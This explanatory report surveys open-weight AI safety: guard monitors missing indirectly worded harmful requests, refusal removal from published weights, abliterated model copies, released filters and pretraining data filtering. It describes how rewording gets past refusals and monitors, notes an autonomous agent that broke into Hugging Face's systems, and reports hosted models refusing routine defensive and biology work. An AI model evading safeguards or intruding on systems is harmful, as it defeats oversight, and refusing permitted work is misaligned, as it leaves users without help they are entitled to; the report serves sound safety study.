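These counts are rough because they cover only 71 answered requests. The gpt-oss-safeguard results are the least stable. Its verdict changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs. The overall pattern is firmer because it also appeared with a second model, Qwen3 32B, although gpt-oss-safeguard showed almost no gap with that model when requests were worded indirectly.

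Far more requests got through in total when they were worded indirectly. With that wording, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those Gemma answered. The filter gpt-oss-safeguard came closest to treating the two groups alike, catching 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones.

Softer wording didn't make most of the answers harmless, which suggests that the model and the monitors were wrong to let many of these requests pass. Karne checked the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the blunt wording but answered in a softer one. For 86% of them, two automatic graders, judging the replies against the original request, both found at least one harmful answer. Two people who read 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful. The gap also appeared in all eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the four guard models, so it doesn't come only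 from the mix of subjects.

### Why the mistakes overlap

Karne's explanation is that both the model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Inside Gemma, the harm signal was much weaker for requests that the model answered than for those it refused, and it fell when the same request was worded more softly. Softer wording weakens both the refusal signal and the harm signal, so a probe that depends on the harm signal tends to miss the same requests as the model. Zhao and colleagues had found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave in place a harm signal that a probe could use.

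Another experiment supports this explanation for Qwen3Guard. Karne calculated the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. Adding this change while the guard read indirect requests, without altering their text, raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. A change calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the guard was reacting to bluntness even where there was no harm to detect. Karne tested only one guard this way, and calls the result consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

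The study argues that a filter "adds nothing" by catching a request the model would refuse anyway. That is true while the model still refuses such requests. If someone has modified the weights to remove its refusals, the filter has to catch the blunt requests too, and recall over all harmful requests becomes the more useful figure.

### Retraining a guard to look past the wording

Karne also tried to correct the problem by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, then tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of these test requests when they were worded indirectly. The table shows the guard's recall on those 105 and how often it wrongly flagged two kinds of harmless request: those worded indirectly, and those containing an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

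| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | .24 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless requests | .42 | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings, ordinary harmless requests | .98 | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in all three wordings | .89 | 1.1% | 9.4% |
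| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing verdicts on harmless text | .88 | 1.1% | 4.8% |

After training on harmful requests in all three wordings, the guard caught almost all of them, but it also tended to flag indirect wording in general. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data largely fixed this, and recall still rose from .24 to .89. The retrained guard's average recall on 24 other tests also rose, from .44 to .55.

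The remaining drawback is more false alarms on harmless questions that contain alarming words. A common remedy is to add harmless examples that resemble harmful requests. When Karne added 1,350 of these from an existing collection, the gain on the 24 other tests disappeared. Many of the added examples were indirect, so the guard seems to have learned that indirect wording means a request is safe. The method in the last row halved the false alarms but lowered recall from .36 to .23 on requests that use persuasion.

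### Can several monitors make up for each other?

Karne tested whether a second monitor would catch requests that the first missed, using all 21 pairs of the seven monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 of them through. Pairs with unchanged settings caught more, but they also flagged more harmless requests. Karne then adjusted each pair to flag no more than 1% of harmless requests in total. Under that limit, no pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone when a request was blocked if either monitor flagged it. Averaging the two monitors' scores did better for one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which let 133 through. All seven monitors together let 184 through.

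This seems to conflict with the finding in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe and a text classifier together stop more attacks than either does alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the gain to differences in how the two ranked exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's rankings were less similar to the text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings were to each other, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data.

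Anthropic's result is about how similar monitors are to each other, while Karne's main result is about how similar a monitor's mistakes are to those of the model it protects. A probe and a text classifier can differ from each other and still both do worst on the requests the model answers. Less similar rankings also don't mean that the monitors' mistakes are independent.

The tests also used different requests. Anthropic's exchanges came from people trying to get past safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Karne used single requests on many subjects, in English only. Anthropic trained its probe on every layer of its model, using data made for that narrow subject. Karne trained each probe on one layer, using 3,000 general examples.

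Karne's results also show a small version of Anthropic's effect. Averaging the scores of Qwen3Guard and the linear probe let 225 of the 344 requests through, compared with 245 for Qwen3Guard alone and 270 for the probe alone. But gpt-oss-safeguard alone let fewer through than the combination did, so replacing a weak monitor could help more than adding a second one.

The most important difference may be that Anthropic's classifiers also read the model's reply, while Karne's monitors read only the request. Even when an indirect question hides its purpose, a useful answer has to contain the harmful information, so a classifier that reads the reply has more to detect. Neither study tested whether such a classifier would catch the answers to Karne's indirect requests.

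## What happens to refusal once the weights are public?

For just over two days in November 2026, customers who requested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts AI models, got answers from a modified version instead. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder had replaced the model with a copy that someone had altered so that it no longer refuses. DeepSeek had published the original weights in September under the permissive MIT licence, as Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. The altered copy was also already public, so the intruder did not have to make it.

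Prime Intellect later ran the replacement on three public sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Harmful requests | Refused by the original | Refused by the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

In total, refusals fell from 600 to 3. The intruder had not changed the chat template, the tokenizer or the serving configuration, so the difference came from the weights. The company found no effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on τ-bench, a test in which a model uses tools to handle customers' requests. A customer who sent only ordinary requests would probably not have noticed the change.

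Two benchmarks can't establish that the rest of the model was intact. Both consist of harmless tasks, so they don't show whether the modified model's answers to harmful requests were correct or useful, and a count of refusals doesn't show that either. The modification could also have damaged something neither test covers, such as the model's readiness to admit that it lacks information. This is plausible because Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal share internal features. Prime Intellect gives no scores for the two tests, so small changes in performance on them are also possible.

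The company advised customers to review their outputs from those days if they had depended on the model's refusals. It could not review the outputs for them because it keeps no record of requests.

### What a developer gives up at release

A developer's classifiers, account checks and logs aren't included when someone downloads the weights, so whoever runs the model has to replace them. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* makes this point about access controls, logging and monitoring. The trained refusal is included in the weights, but whoever downloads them can remove it. Removing it is enough to expose dangerous abilities because, according to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), "the underlying capabilities stay in the parameters".

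The developer also can't take a release back. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about terrorist misuse of AI, argues that people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model, which makes releasing one "potentially catastrophically irreversible".

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how suddenly a developer's control ends once the weights are public. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai warned that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners during that time, in controlled environments. Z.ai could still choose its users and cut any of them off. It then released the weights under an MIT licence,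 as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. On August 31, within days of the release, an American start-up launched a version with most of the refusals removed.

### Measuring the safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, proposed a way to measure how much dangerous ability a model's safeguards hold back. They tested five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 405 billion weights, and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion, before and after removing each model's safeguards.

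They needed two measurements. The first was accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that is relevant to weapons and attacks. The second was compliance, the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests that the model answered. They multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

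safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance with dangerous requests. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of these requests, while modified ones answered up to 95%. If compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, the gap between the original and modified versions is about 0.50 for the smallest (0.55 × 0.90) and about 0.77 for the largest (0.85 × 0.90).

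So the gap widened with model size in both families. With safeguards on, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, though Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because it complied more often. A developer who tested only the intact models would have seen almost no difference in danger between a model that runs on a phone and one that needs a rack of servers.

Dombrowski and colleagues tried two methods of removing safeguards. One lowered the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models, and the other had little effect. Prime Intellect's finding that removing refusals left a model's ability unaffected may therefore not hold for every modified copy.

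The absolute scores should be read with caution. Each question offers four choices, so a model that knew nothing would get 25% right by guessing and, at 95% compliance, would score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure would be too high if models do worse on real dangerous tasks than on the harmless questions used as stand-ins.

The researchers had a language model write the dangerous requests, then used Llama Guard to discard those it classified as safe. Given what Karne found about guard models and blunt wording, this probably left mostly blunt requests, which intact models refuse most readily. If an attacker worded requests more softly, the intact models would refuse fewer of them and the gap would be smaller.

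### Results from 2026 models

More recent tests have each measured part of this gap. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which covers the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai's service did not affect the results.

The unmodified GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused in 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). CAISI suggests that the model's refusals don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks unless the request is overtly malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, but those models, unlike GLM-5.2, ran with their companies' filters on.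 CAISI did not test copies with refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though a download of those models would not include all of the safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests after Anthropic's researchers removed its restrictions.

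Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model also built working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because of this ability. As a competitor of Z.ai, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the contrast, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities highly in its own assessment, published that month.

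Removing refusals matters more as open models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

### Thousands of ready-made copies

People who want a model without refusals can usually download one. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags, such as "abliterated," indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, puts the number of abliterated models at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new guardrail-free models in July 2025 and 822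 in April 2026.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more widely, looking beyond tags and using a language model to sort the results. It found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models, 8,164 held compressed copies, and the rest held merged models and datasets. The compressed copies, two thirds of the total, make the models easier to obtain and run but add no new ones. The study also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended such a model.

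The number of people who use them is much less certain. ThreatDown reports 22 million downloads in 30 days, but *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models in general, warns that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate such figures, especially for small models. Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to many users.

Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses isn't necessarily designed for any of these. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose publisher had marketed it for offensive hacking, but it left up others with similar descriptions and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals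 could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing finished models to everyone. Taking a model down may make it harder for newcomers to get, but doesn't affect copies people have already saved.

### Selling access to a model that doesn't refuse

The start-up that modified GLM-5.3 lets customers use the model without downloading it. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the Palo Alto company sells what it describes as AI that "doesn't say no". It lists offensive cyber work, red teaming and testing AI agents as uses, and says its changes left the original model's reasoning and coding ability intact. A spokesperson said its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. In October the company added a cheaper product based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for "product owners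 and defenders".

Critics doubt that only defenders will use it. Wright reported in October 2026 that TechCrunch journalists found the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help grow a dangerous pathogen. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicts a "grey market" of companies selling modified versions of other developers' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it "alarming" that American companies sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

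A hosted service at least has an operator. The start-up could check who its customers are, add a filter or close an account, but nobody can do this for a copy on a private computer.

For the same reason, researchers have little evidence about what people do with these models. The NPR story describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI for research on explosives, and forum users who discussed using modified models for scam calls, but these are anecdotes. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert pointed out on October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence that no harm occurred, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a model on the attacker's own machine sends no records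 to its developer.

### What trained refusal still does

Most people never modify a model, so its refusals keep working as the developer left them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, although it identifies highly motivated attackers as a remaining concern. The original DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 98 of 100 requests on JailbreakBench when run without DeepSeek's servers. A small company that builds a homework app on an unmodified open model gets that protection even if it never installs a filter.

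Refusal can also interrupt someone who is drifting towards harm without having planned it. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some refusal-removed models cheerfully encourage users who talk about building a bomb. He worries most about isolated people, whom such a model could lead further towards harm. Such a person may never look for a modified model, and an unmodified one would often refuse.

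How well trained refusal protects against deliberate misuse depends on how hard it is to get around. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that removing refusals once took a senior data scientist but that ordinary users can now do it. People can also download copies with the refusals already removed, so trained refusal now mainly stops those who act on impulse or don't know that such copies exist.

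### Why some defenders want models that don't refuse

Security staff often need to do what an attacker would, such as write an exploit to check whether a flaw is serious. They may also want to use a model on confidential code or logs that they can't send to an outside provider. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their most cyber-capable models to organisations that register, but those models run on someone else's servers, and the provider decides who qualifies.

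The standard example is an attack in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems (Gil, 2026, *Hugging Face*). The attack apparently came from a test at OpenAI that had gone wrong. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* reports that a commercially hosted model refused to analyze the attack logs, so Hugging Face used an open model instead.

The case shows that refusals can obstruct defence in an emergency. It is weaker support for removing refusals altogether, because the open model credited in the account, one without "excessive guardrails", may not have been a copy with its refusals removed. The original GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit tasks, so some defenders may not need a modified copy.

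People who build safeguards have a more direct need for models that don't refuse. Anthropic and the Qwen team, for instance, used models without refusal training to generate examples for their classifiers. Hunter says law enforcement agencies could use modified models to simulate terrorist plots.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that removes refusals, makes a broader argument about who should control AI. He told NPR that AI models are tools, that a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable to ask them, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in" their power. His argument does not depend on defenders having a use for such models.

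Even experts who see benefits in unrestricted models disagree about whether those benefits justify open distribution. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Woodward, despite his criticism of Hugging Face, considers such models effective tools for investigating vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, thinks the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks, because whoever releases a model loses control of it. Andrew Arditi, who worked on the 2024 research into the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle ground between full developer control and almost no restrictions, so that users could adapt a model without removing all its safeguards.

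## Can a filter be released along with an open model?

A developer can include a filter in the same download as an open model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Stability AI included one with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, in August 2022. According to *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the software package contained a safety classifier by default, and users could easily adjust its settings.

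The developers did not document how this "safety checker" worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the code. The checker ran after the model had finished a picture. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The checker compared the picture's list with 17 stored lists, each of which stood for an unwanted concept:

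similarity = (image · concept) / (|image| × |concept|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom corrects for the size of the numbers, so identical lists score 1. Each of the 17 concepts had its own threshold, and a picture that scored above any of them came out black. If a picture resembled one of three further concepts, all depictions of children, the checker lowered the 17 thresholds.

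The download contained the numbers for each concept but not the words. Rando and colleagues identified the words and found that all 17 concepts were sexual. The checker therefore let through violence and gore, including violent pictures of children. It also blacked out 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden or an unnamed man. The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content, but this also meant that someone building an app couldn't know that violence needed a second filter.

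CompVis, the research group behind the model, lists the checker's 1.22 gigabytes of weights in a separate folder on its download page, *stable-diffusion-v1-4*. The developers had added the checker only three days before the public release, and researchers with early access had used the model without it. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed text for the model's page that described use with the checker as "the intended use". But a person running Stable Diffusion at home could leave the checker out and get the same pictures, with none blacked out.

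Because the checker was separate, people could also add it to other models. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a forum thread about a later version, one participant thought the checker wasn't tied to any particular version of Stable Diffusion. By then Stability AI had also changed the model itself by removing nude images from the training data for version 2, as The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports.

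### Filters for language models

Meta recommends filters most firmly. In *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the model card for one of its open models, it writes that large language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that developers "should deploy" protections such as Llama Guard. Meta's own demonstration software includes these protections by default.

The Llama 4 licence, which Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reproduces in full, does not require a filter. Anyone who distributes the model must display the words "Built with Llama", and users must follow a separate acceptable use policy. The licence makes each user solely responsible for deciding whether a use is appropriate.

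Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Shieldstral, a guard model from the French AI company Mistral, all use the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence lets people use, change and redistribute a model without running a filter. OpenAI adds a short usage policy for gpt-oss, and Google's image filter, ShieldGemma 2, comes with a list of prohibited uses.

Most of these developers leave the rules to the operator, who writes the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and sets the strictness of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Google warns in its *ShieldGemma model card* that the results depend heavily on how the operator words the safety principles. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard almost three months after gpt-oss. It doesn't offer gpt-oss through its own API or ChatGPT, so it can't filter what people do with the model.

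Someone choosing a model also needs to know whether the developer tested it with a filter. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Llama 4 together with Llama Guard 3, a filter that checked both requests and replies. Those tests don't show how Llama 4 behaves for someone who downloads only the model. Google DeepMind states in *Gemma 4 31B* that it ran all safety tests "without safety filters" and found few policy violations. That result applies to the downloaded model, although Google gives no violation rates.

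In OpenAI's tests, reported in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, the gpt-oss models themselves resist jailbreaks about as well as the company's closed model o4-mini, but they are worse at following the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it. A developer who writes "never discuss this subject" in the system prompt therefore gets less protection than with o4-mini, which strengthens the case for a separate filter.

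The filters also make many mistakes. In Meta's own tests on replies in English, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught an average of 43% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones. If the English false positive rate held in ordinary use, a company whose chatbot wrote 10,000 harmless replies a day would block 1,100 of them. The real number would probably be lower, since test sets tend to contain more borderline cases than everyday traffic does.

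### Shieldstral

Mistral released Shieldstral on August 4, 2026. In Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the company argues that no single list of forbidden categories suits every product, because the same text can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental health platform. The operator therefore writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The classifier reads the question and the content, then gives a raw score to each of the words "yes" and "no". A formula turns these into a number between 0 and 1:

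score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If "yes" gets 2 and "no" gets 1, the result is about 0.73. This is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the classifier would flag the content.

Mistral trained the model on 54.1 million examples, about 45 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3Guard. The totals aren't fully comparable, because Mistral often deliberately paired the same text with several questions. For instance, a text about a kidnapping is harmful, but the right answer to a question about physical violence may be "no". According to *Shieldstral* (2026), such pairs teach the classifier to apply the policy in the question instead of flagging anything that looks dangerous. The classifier scored an F1 of 91.3% on Mistral's own test of this skill, which used categories different from those in training, and an average of 84.9% on general text tests.

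Shieldstral has 3 billion weights and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* describes it as "self-hosted only", so operators have to run it themselves. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* warns that disguised text and very long documents can make it less reliable. The scores reported there are for the classifier alone, so they don't show how much safer the classifier makes a chatbot.

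### A test on biology requests

Within days of the release, the biotechnology company LatchBio tested Shieldstral and five other published classifiers on biosecurity tasks adapted from the benchmark *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Researchers mainly from LatchBio and another company, American Wetware, had published the benchmark in July. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks, of which 61 are routine analyses taken from published research. The other 46 are fictional requests that look ordinary but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. In one, for example, the user asks for help producing a protein that can be identified as a toxin only from the attached sequence.

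The July study covered 16 combinations of agent software and hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed threats, and most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed threats. Wintermute and colleagues attribute most refusals to the companies' filters. With GPT-5.5, for instance, a filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%. The split is less certain for Claude because the study counted every response with the stop reason "refusal" as a filter block, and some of those may have been the model's own refusals.

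These products combine several safeguards, so LatchBio tested published classifiers on their own, using 33 of the concealed threats and 40 of the routine tasks. It pasted the data files into the text, ran each classifier three times and took the majority verdict. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard also received a written biosecurity policy. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports results on both the threats and the routine tasks for four classifiers, which are shown in the table.

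| Classifier | Concealed threats flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its most aggressive threshold | 24% | over 50% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Qwen3Guard flagged 14 of the 40 routine tasks and WildGuard flagged 11. A filter that approved everything would have been right on 40 of the 73 tasks, or 55%. Llama Guard 4, which did best, was right on 58%, and with so few tasks that difference could be chance. Changing Shieldstral's threshold couldn't help much, because Shieldstral tended to give routine tasks higher danger scores than threats. In LatchBio's comparison, a random threat scored higher than a random routine task only 41% of the time.

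The classifiers seemed to react to names. Five of the six flagged a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, and four flagged a diagnostic test for Ebola. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to routine research and 3 times to real threats. It caught most of the threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. Karne found a similar pattern with blunt and indirect wording, but here even a classifier that ignored wording would have needed to interpret the attached data.

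That makes the test unusually hard. The experts had designed the threats to get past a surface check, and a classifier that reads the text once, without tools, can't analyse a DNA sequence properly. On HarmBench, whose harmful requests are more direct, Mistral reports F1 scores of 99.4% for Shieldstral and 97.9% for Llama Guard 4. LatchBio's title also claims more than the test supports. Nobody generated a weapon design, and the classifiers checked only requests, so the results don't show whether the classifiers would have caught a dangerous reply. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because the full set of tasks is restricted for security reasons.

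LatchBio works on AI agents for biology, so it benefits if filters block fewer biology questions. That is a reason to be cautious about its choice of routine tasks, since a strict developer might reasonably want to block some of them. It is less of a reason to doubt the threats it found that filters missed, because those findings support better filters and don't help a company that wants fewer blocks.

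### Who runs the model, and whom the filter can stop

The protection a published filter gives depends on who runs the model. The table assumes the operator has installed the filter and that it works reasonably well.

| Operator | Mistakes by honest users | Misuse by customers or users | Misuse by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host with many customers | Helps | Helps, if customers can't switch it off | No protection |
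| Company serving its own users | Helps | Helps | No protection |
| Individual at home | Helps | Only if other people use the computer | No protection |

A cloud host controls its servers, so it can filter every request much as the developer of a closed model does. But hosts often leave filtering to the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E*, the company's ready-made Llama 4 service doesn't use Llama Guard, although its services for earlier Llama models did. Customers who want Llama Guard must set it up separately and send it each prompt and reply. The Llama 4 service accepts about 1.3 million tokens at a time, but Llama Guard accepts only 128,000, so it can't check the longest prompts in one pass.

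Replicate, another host, divides the responsibility differently. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, people who use certain image models on its website always get a safety checker, while API customers can turn it off, for instance to use their own. This protects casual visitors from unwanted pictures but does little to stop an API customer from generating such pictures on purpose, unless Replicate notices by other means.

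An organization that runs an open model for its own users can adapt the filter to their needs. A school could block questions about weapons, while a hospital could allow questions about poisons that a public chatbot would refuse. Pupils and patients have no access to the weights or the filter's settings, so the filter can catch deliberate misuse as well as accidents. However, an employee who administers the server is in effect an operator and can switch the filter off.

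At home, the operator and the user are usually the same person. A filter can still be useful there, because someone who asks for a picture of a beach may not want nudity in it, and a parent can set up a filter on a child's computer. Stability AI described its classifier as a way to remove pictures that "may not be desired by the model user". But a user who does want the forbidden output can remove the filter.

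The same is true of a business that wants to sell forbidden output. The start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 with most refusals removed could download Llama Guard or Shieldstral today, but neither licence requires it to. A developer could add such a requirement to its licence and might be able to enforce it against a known company, but it would have no practical way to find out that someone at home had broken it.

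## Can protection be built into the weights so that it survives modification?

An operator can leave out a filter, so protection against the operator has to be in the weights. Trained refusal is in the weights but easy to remove, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or to make refusal more durable. They don't expect either protection to be permanent. Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that training burdensome.

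### Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining

Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text, then compared the models' knowledge of biology relevant to weapons.

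The filter first checks every training document against a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 specialised documents. About 92% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to cause concern and pass straight through. A small classifier then scores the rest and removes those it rates as dangerous. For example, it might keep an article on hospital hygiene that names several pathogens, which the blocklist alone would remove. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model.

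The researchers relied mostly on the blocklist. They removed every document it flagged from the main body of pretraining text, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier for only one model, in a final phase of training on more specialised text, where it cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. But *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the classifier's recall as 98% and its precision as 44%, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

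To measure the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used public multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

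The researchers then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of specialised biology text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates). The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid one of the other safeguards. Companies often adapt open models to their own documents, and could weaken a fragile safeguard by accident.

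Filtering the training data changes the base model, which has not been trained to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their filtered models to follow instructions or refuse, so the low scores reflect missing knowledge. Removing refusals would not restore that knowledge.

### When someone supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the summaries. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well when given the summaries. A search tool could supply such text automatically.

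O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone who can find the text with a search tool could also read it without a model, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is less reassuring for long tasks. Human experts find answers on the web more effectively than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same holds for models, though they know of no direct test in large ones. If they are right, a model without the background knowledge would be a worse research assistant even with a search tool, so filtering would still give some protection.

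A method called circuit breaking trains a finished model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal activity. Models trained this way did badly on the questions even when the prompt included the summary. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best results across the attacks tested, but no combination withstood both further training on dangerous text and having the answer supplied in the prompt.

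O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on false biology, hoping this would make it harder to teach them the correct facts later. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because it made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Later tests of filtering

In 2026 several groups tested filtering on other subjects and with models of other sizes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens. The second method could keep an article about farming in the training data without its sentence on food poisoning.

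Token filtering did less damage to neighbouring subjects than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability, and both methods worked better in larger models. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing, compared with about one 30th for document filtering.

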